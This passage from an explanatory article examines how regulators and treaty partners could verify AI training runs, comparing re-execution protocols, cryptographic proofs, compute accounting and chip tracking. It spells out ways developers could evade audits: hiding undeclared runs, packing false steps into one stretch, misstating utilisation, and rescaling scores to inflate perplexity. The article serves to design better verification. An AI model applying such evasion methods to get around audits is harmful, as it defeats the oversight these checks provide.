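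Liu and Sharma therefore tested whether hidden changes could do any harm. They tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-weight model without changing its fingerprint, but all the altered models they report were still detectable from their fingerprints. In a separate test with random changes, the undetected ones had almost no effect on the model's output. Both tests compared fingerprints directly and allowed for rounding. But the protocol stores only a hash of each fingerprint and requires an exact match, so an auditor whose chips round differently might wrongly reject an honestly trained model.

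The researchers also trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, split across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma report that the system does best in such split runs, where it can copy data while the chips communicate. Detection rates for undeclared, omitted and substituted data closely matched the theory. The system almost always detected amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. However, the false data in those tests were spread evenly over the run. The same amount packed into a few steps would be far more likely to escape detection.

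### A trusted program on the suspect's computer

The whole record depends on the attestation program, which holds the signing keys and decides when to order replays. It runs on the developer's machines, but the developer must not be able to alter it or copy its keys. The security proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the program ran correctly. For speed, the working system instead scrambles the program's code to hide the keys, and Liu and Sharma do not claim that this is fully secure. They tested it by asking an AI coding agent to produce a false record that would pass, and the agent had not succeeded after eight hours. An attack by a government with months to work and direct access to the hardware would be a much harder test.

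The verifier must also know the initial weights and optimizer state, and the system does not establish where they came from. To stop a developer from declaring a stolen model as the starting point, an auditor would have to require either starting weights generated from a jointly drawn seed or a separate record for the starting model.

Two more assumptions prevent other kinds of cheating. The update program must be small, because a large one could contain hidden training data. Each run must also have a single-use number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so the developer can't keep restarting until no replay falls on a false step.

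### OVIG: a committee repeats longer stretches

*OVIG* relies on a committee outside the developer's premises. A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer saves a checkpoint every s steps. Committee members then use their own chips to re-run randomly selected intervals between checkpoints.

The tolerance for rounding applies to gradients. At the end of a stretch, each member computes one gradient at the weights it reached and another at the weights the provider recorded, then checks how far the two gradients differ. The limits are based on differences measured in honest runs on ten types of chip, multiplied by three as a safety margin. In the tests, at most 1.1% of honest stretches exceeded a limit measured under different conditions.

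Comparing gradients left a provider much less room to tamper with the model than comparing weights directly. In one test, the attacker tried to change a language model's answers to chosen inputs while staying within the tolerance. With stretches of 2,000 steps, every attempt succeeded against the weight-distance check, and none succeeded against the gradient check. Ordinary benchmarks would not have caught the tampering, since a similar attack that had no tolerance to stay within moved accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

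Longer stretches between checkpoints save storage and computation. The estimates are for a million steps of fine-tuning that update 24.9 million of the weights in a 4-billion-weight model. Saving every 2,000th step instead of every step would cut storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. With a checkpoint at every step, auditing 1% of the run would make the total computation 8.2 times that of unverified training. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, auditing 5% would add only 14.3%. That figure may be too low, because five committee members who each repeat 5% of the steps would together do a quarter as much computation as the training.

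| | Training Witnesses | OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the steps | The developer's chips, under the attestation program | A committee, on its own chips |
| What the draw selects | Single steps | Whole stretches |
| What the check compares | Weight fingerprint, optimizer state and one weight | Gradients, within a measured tolerance |
| Reported overhead | Up to 19% more time, replaying 1% | 14.3% more computation, auditing 5% |
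| Setting for that figure | Training 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning 24.9 million weights |
| Whom or what to trust | The attestation program | A majority of the committee |

Sampling whole stretches of steps makes concentrated cheating harder to catch. A million steps contain 500 stretches of 2,000, and a 5% audit checks 25 of them. A provider who packs 500 false steps into one stretch has a 95% chance of avoiding the audit. Training Witnesses samples each step separately, so even with a 1% replay rate it would catch at least one of those 500 steps 99% of the time, provided they show up in the fingerprint or optimizer state.

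OVIG is meant to make such gambles unprofitable. For the fine-tuning job above, a deposit of about $493 would be enough at a 5% audit rate. The required deposit also depends on what the provider would gain if the fraud succeeded. If one false stretch were worth $1 billion to a developer, the deposit would have to be about $21 billion.

### Code, data and suitable chips

Re-running takes less computation than proving, but for a large model it still requires a data centre. Repeating 1% of the Llama 3.1 405B run would occupy about 164 H100 chips for 67 days at the speed of the original run. The auditor couldn't just run a handful of chips for longer, because even one step needs the whole model in memory. At a typical 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages, the model needs about 6.5 TB, which would fill at least 81 such chips. If the developer uses hardware of its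 own design, the auditor may be unable to obtain suitable chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then repeat a chosen stretch itself, saving checkpoints more often until the pieces between them are small enough for the auditor to check.

The auditor also needs the training code, the checkpoints and the data for the selected steps, which are the trade secrets a zero-knowledge proof would protect. OVIG makes the starting model and the dataset public and sends the committee the checkpoints it needs. Training Witnesses discloses less, and an ordinary processor can check its record, but only because the auditor trusts a program on the developer's machines to handle the secrets.

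Choi and colleagues propose running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would give the auditor only hashes and supply the matching data and weights to the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar data centre for treaty partners, which would repeat a declared workload and report only whether the declaration was correct. Both sides would have to believe that the data centre leaks nothing else, which could require new AI hardware or very strict security.

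## What a verified run would tell a regulator or a treaty partner

If a trusted data centre or a cryptographic proof confirms every step of a declared run, the auditor knows how one model was trained. But a limit on training compute applies to all of a developer's training, and a developer can break it in a run it never declares.

A proof of training can expose a developer that declares training it did not do, for example to pass off a stolen model as its own. But no proof about the declared run can show whether the developer also did training that it left out of the declaration.

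Suppose a developer declares that half of the 32,768 H100 chips in its data centre carried out a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about 67 days, and proves every step. In the same 67 days, the other half could carry out a second run just as large, at almost four times the AI Act's threshold. The auditor would receive the same valid proof whether those other 16,384 chips trained another model, answered customers' questions or stood idle.

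The proof also doesn't show when or where the computation happened. A developer could do the declared run earlier, or on chips elsewhere, and present it as the work of chips that were busy with something else. If the developer and the auditor draw the run's seed together, the run can't have started before the draw, but linking it to particular chips requires evidence from the data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the heavier burden of proof for negative claims as one difficulty in checking AI agreements. A developer can show that a run happened by producing its record, but to show that no other run happened, it has to account for everything its chips did.

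### Accounting for the chips' time

In compute accounting, the auditor works out how much computing the known chips could have done and subtracts the declared uses it has verified. The remainder is an upper limit on undeclared use. In the example, the chips provide about 53 million chip-hours in 67 days, and the declared run accounts for half of them. The developer would have to account for most of the other half, leaving too little for a forbidden run. This would also make it harder to secretly repeat a run until a favourable seed comes up, since every attempt uses chip-hours.

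The subtraction gives developers a reason to declare training that never happened, because they can then use the chip-hours attributed to the invented run for something else. Baker and colleagues describe subtler tricks, such as submitting nearly the same workload twice or padding code with operations that the chips never carry out. A proof of training would expose a wholly invented run, which makes the accounting more reliable. It would not expose a duplicate, because the proof is valid both times, so the auditor also has to compare submissions.

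Converting operations into chip-hours is difficult. The simplest of Baker and colleagues' formulas is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into the declared operations. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the code. Suppose the auditor assumes 40% for the Llama-sized run, but the developer's engineers reach 50%. The run then takes 54 days instead of 67, and in the 13 days left over the same chips can do another 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just short of the AI Act's threshold. The auditor could assume 50% to be safe, but then an honest developer at 40% can't explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers to reach the assumed efficiency.

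The auditor could instead use power meters to estimate how many operations the chips performed, but chips often do some operations twice. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A proof of training would confirm the 10²⁵, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations were recomputation or a second, hidden run.

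Counting operations gives a partial answer. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two operations per weight per token to the usual six, which brings the total to about 1.33 × 10²⁵. A developer whose chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ should therefore be able to show what else it recomputed. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of performed to declared operations. The strictest cap would forbid all recomputation, which would make training substantially less efficient.

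The third method compares the chips' physical signature, such as the pattern of power use over time, with the one the declared workload should produce. A violator might be able to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours and still imitate its signature.

Some evidence doesn't depend on these estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod can still answer text queries, which need little traffic, but it can't exchange gradients quickly enough to take part in a large run. The developer in the example could split its other 16,384 chips into 128 such pods without having to reveal what code they ran. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras. The method may stop working if developers find ways to train with much less communication.

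The acceptable size of the remainder depends on how many chips the developer has. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every chip-hour, sort the total into research that makes models more capable and other uses, and publish audited figures, perhaps every two weeks. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 500,000 H100s, 6% would be 30,000 chips, nearly twice as many as were used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

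All of this covers only chips the auditor knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on one analysis to claim that outsiders can detect a hidden facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s. It warns that nobody has established how small a facility they could find, and that deliberate concealment needs more study. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the AI Act's threshold in 29 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres.

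### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide the auditor's task into four subgoals:

- **1.A:** The declared uses of chips took place as described.
- **1.B:** Those uses comply with the rules.
- **2.A:** Known clusters did no large undeclared work.
- **2.B:** There are no large hidden clusters.

They then describe six layers of verification, each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, achieve all four subgoals without the other layers.

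| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips | Full coverage requires redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices, plus re-running of declared work | Imprecise; needs a trusted cluster |
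| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Third parties can't easily check it |

Re-execution and proofs of training both serve subgoal 1.A. In the sensor layer, re-execution confirms the declared work, while the meters help show whether that work accounts for all of the chips' use. A proof of training could replace re-execution, but the auditor would still need the meters.

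Even for subgoal 1.A, the auditor has to look at the code. A proof or a re-run confirms that the declared code turns the declared data into the declared weights. Baker and colleagues point out that the "training" code could simply copy finished weights out of the data file, in which case every step would pass. They suggest accepting only code with the structure of gradient descent,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + u(g₁, …, gₜ),

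where each g is the gradient of a loss and u is a simple update rule, perhaps limited to 10,000 characters so that nobody can hide a model in it. The auditor can recompute the gradients with its own program.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues count 287 names on the published contributor list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of these people might reveal a large hidden run. This protection weakens as AI does more of the developers' work.

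### What existed by late 2026

Political interest in verification grew in 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies asked Washington in July to make itself able to "pace" automated AI research by coordinating with other countries. The institute recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

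Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and receive a signed result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic for confidential safety evaluations. Developers can also use open-source software to produce a limited certificate of how a model was made. But researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

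More ambitious hardware is still at the design stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor that attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Each subsequent processor adds its own computation to the count and passes the receipt on, so the finished weights come with a total for the whole run. The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such hardware would take two to five years to develop, and that a system for re-running declared work in a mutually trusted data centre would take one to five.

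Both sides must trust the processor, which is hard to arrange between rivals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to remove the need for a shared trusted processor by fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A, so it could help with both false declarations and undeclared work. *Training Witnesses* tests software that records a run and replays random steps, using models of up to 2 billion weights.

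Checks on where the chips are may come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the US government, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. Some would confirm that exported chips are still where they should be, and others would check who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods for export controls but suggest they could also help monitor international agreements.

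The field building these tools is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May workshop that brought together over 100 researchers and engineers working on cryptographic proofs, recomputation, sensors and related methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification tools might check, including that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one claim.

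In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a joint assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They divide the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. Judging by the names, inspections would belong to the first group, proofs of training to the second, and monitoring built into chips or data centres to the third. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

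### A limit measured by perplexity

States or companies could agree to limit a model's abilities, as measured by perplexity, for example. Such a rule might seem easier to verify than a rule about the model's training.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In the earlier biomedical example, loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so perplexity fell from 3.7 to 2.7. The limit would therefore be a minimum, and a model could go below it only if its developer had shown adequate safeguards.

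An outcome proof such as zkLLMPoT could show whether a committed model is above the floor without revealing its weights or requiring a record of its training.

However, such proofs were designed for developers who want to show that a model is good. Under a floor, a developer near the limit wants its model to look bad, and can easily arrange this. Suppose a model gives one of two possible next words a probability of 90% and is right nine times in ten. Its perplexity is 1.38. If the developer halves the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, the split becomes 75% to 25% and the perplexity rises to 1.49. The proof would be valid, but anyone running the model could recover the original probabilities by doubling the scores. An auditor could defeat this trick by asking for the lowest perplexity that any rescaling produces, but a developer could find other ways to make a model look worse.

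Perplexity can also fail to reflect real improvements. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so even an accurate proof would not reveal the change. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to rely more on this kind of training.

A valid proof would also not show whether the committed model is the developer's strongest. A company could commit to last year's model and keep a better one for its own research. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring states to share access to their best models, which raises the same difficulty. To verify compliance, an auditor would have to establish that the shared model outperforms all the developer's others, which means finding out what other models exist.

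Compute accounting could put an upper bound on how much training a hidden model has had, but this gives only a rough idea of the model's abilities. A developer could improve a declared model with comparatively little extra computation. A developer that stole a better model would have no training to account for, although running it at scale would still take chip-hours.

### Whether cryptographic proofs should come first

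The main argument for prioritizing cryptographic proofs is that they don't require rivals to trust each other's hardware or hand over their secrets. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement of compute thresholds currently relies on self-reporting, and they expect that without technical verification, international agreements will remain declarations of intent. According to an article in Lawfare, the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without revealing secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says that modern cryptography can prove that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data.

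The other methods all require more trust. Inspectors who read the code see some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Chip-level records are only as reliable as the chip's security, and if that security has a design flaw, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Re-execution requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets or falsify results.

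People who would prioritise other verification methods can argue that proofs of training are expensive and solve little of the problem, since they serve only subgoal 1.A. Suppose re-execution would catch 99% of false declarations, but searches for undeclared training would catch only half of it. A violator would choose undeclared training, so using proofs to raise the 99% to 100% would achieve almost nothing. Money spent on chip tracking or whistleblower programmes would do more.

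Inspectors are also available now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that greater access can often make up for immature technology, because an inspector who can read the code doesn't need a new kind of chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly draws on earlier treaties to recommend starting with an incomplete system whose gaps states can close quickly once they have the political will. But it also calls for privacy-preserving ways to inspect hardware, since states may refuse access that exposes their secrets.

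The argument about the weakest part is persuasive as long as undeclared training is easier to hide than a false declaration. If chip tracking and accounting improve, or if governments refuse to put their code and weights in a shared data centre, the case for proofs becomes much stronger.

Governments may not have to choose yet between an isolated facility and zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates recording the evidence from evaluating it. Network taps would collect data during the run, and the developer would commit to the records. Auditors would later check random samples in an isolated facility or, once the technology is ready, through zero-knowledge proofs. Proofs were originally the fallback. In an update to a working draft on this subject, Naci Cankaya says the draft underestimated how soon proofs would be practical, and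 that they could remove much of the burden of securing an isolated facility.

Postponing the choice between re-running and proof only works if the records suit both methods. An auditor can re-run a floating-point calculation on similar chips, but most proof systems need integers, and converting a finished run to integers can change its result. To allow both methods, a developer would have to choose its number formats, fix its random seeds and commit to its data before training starts.
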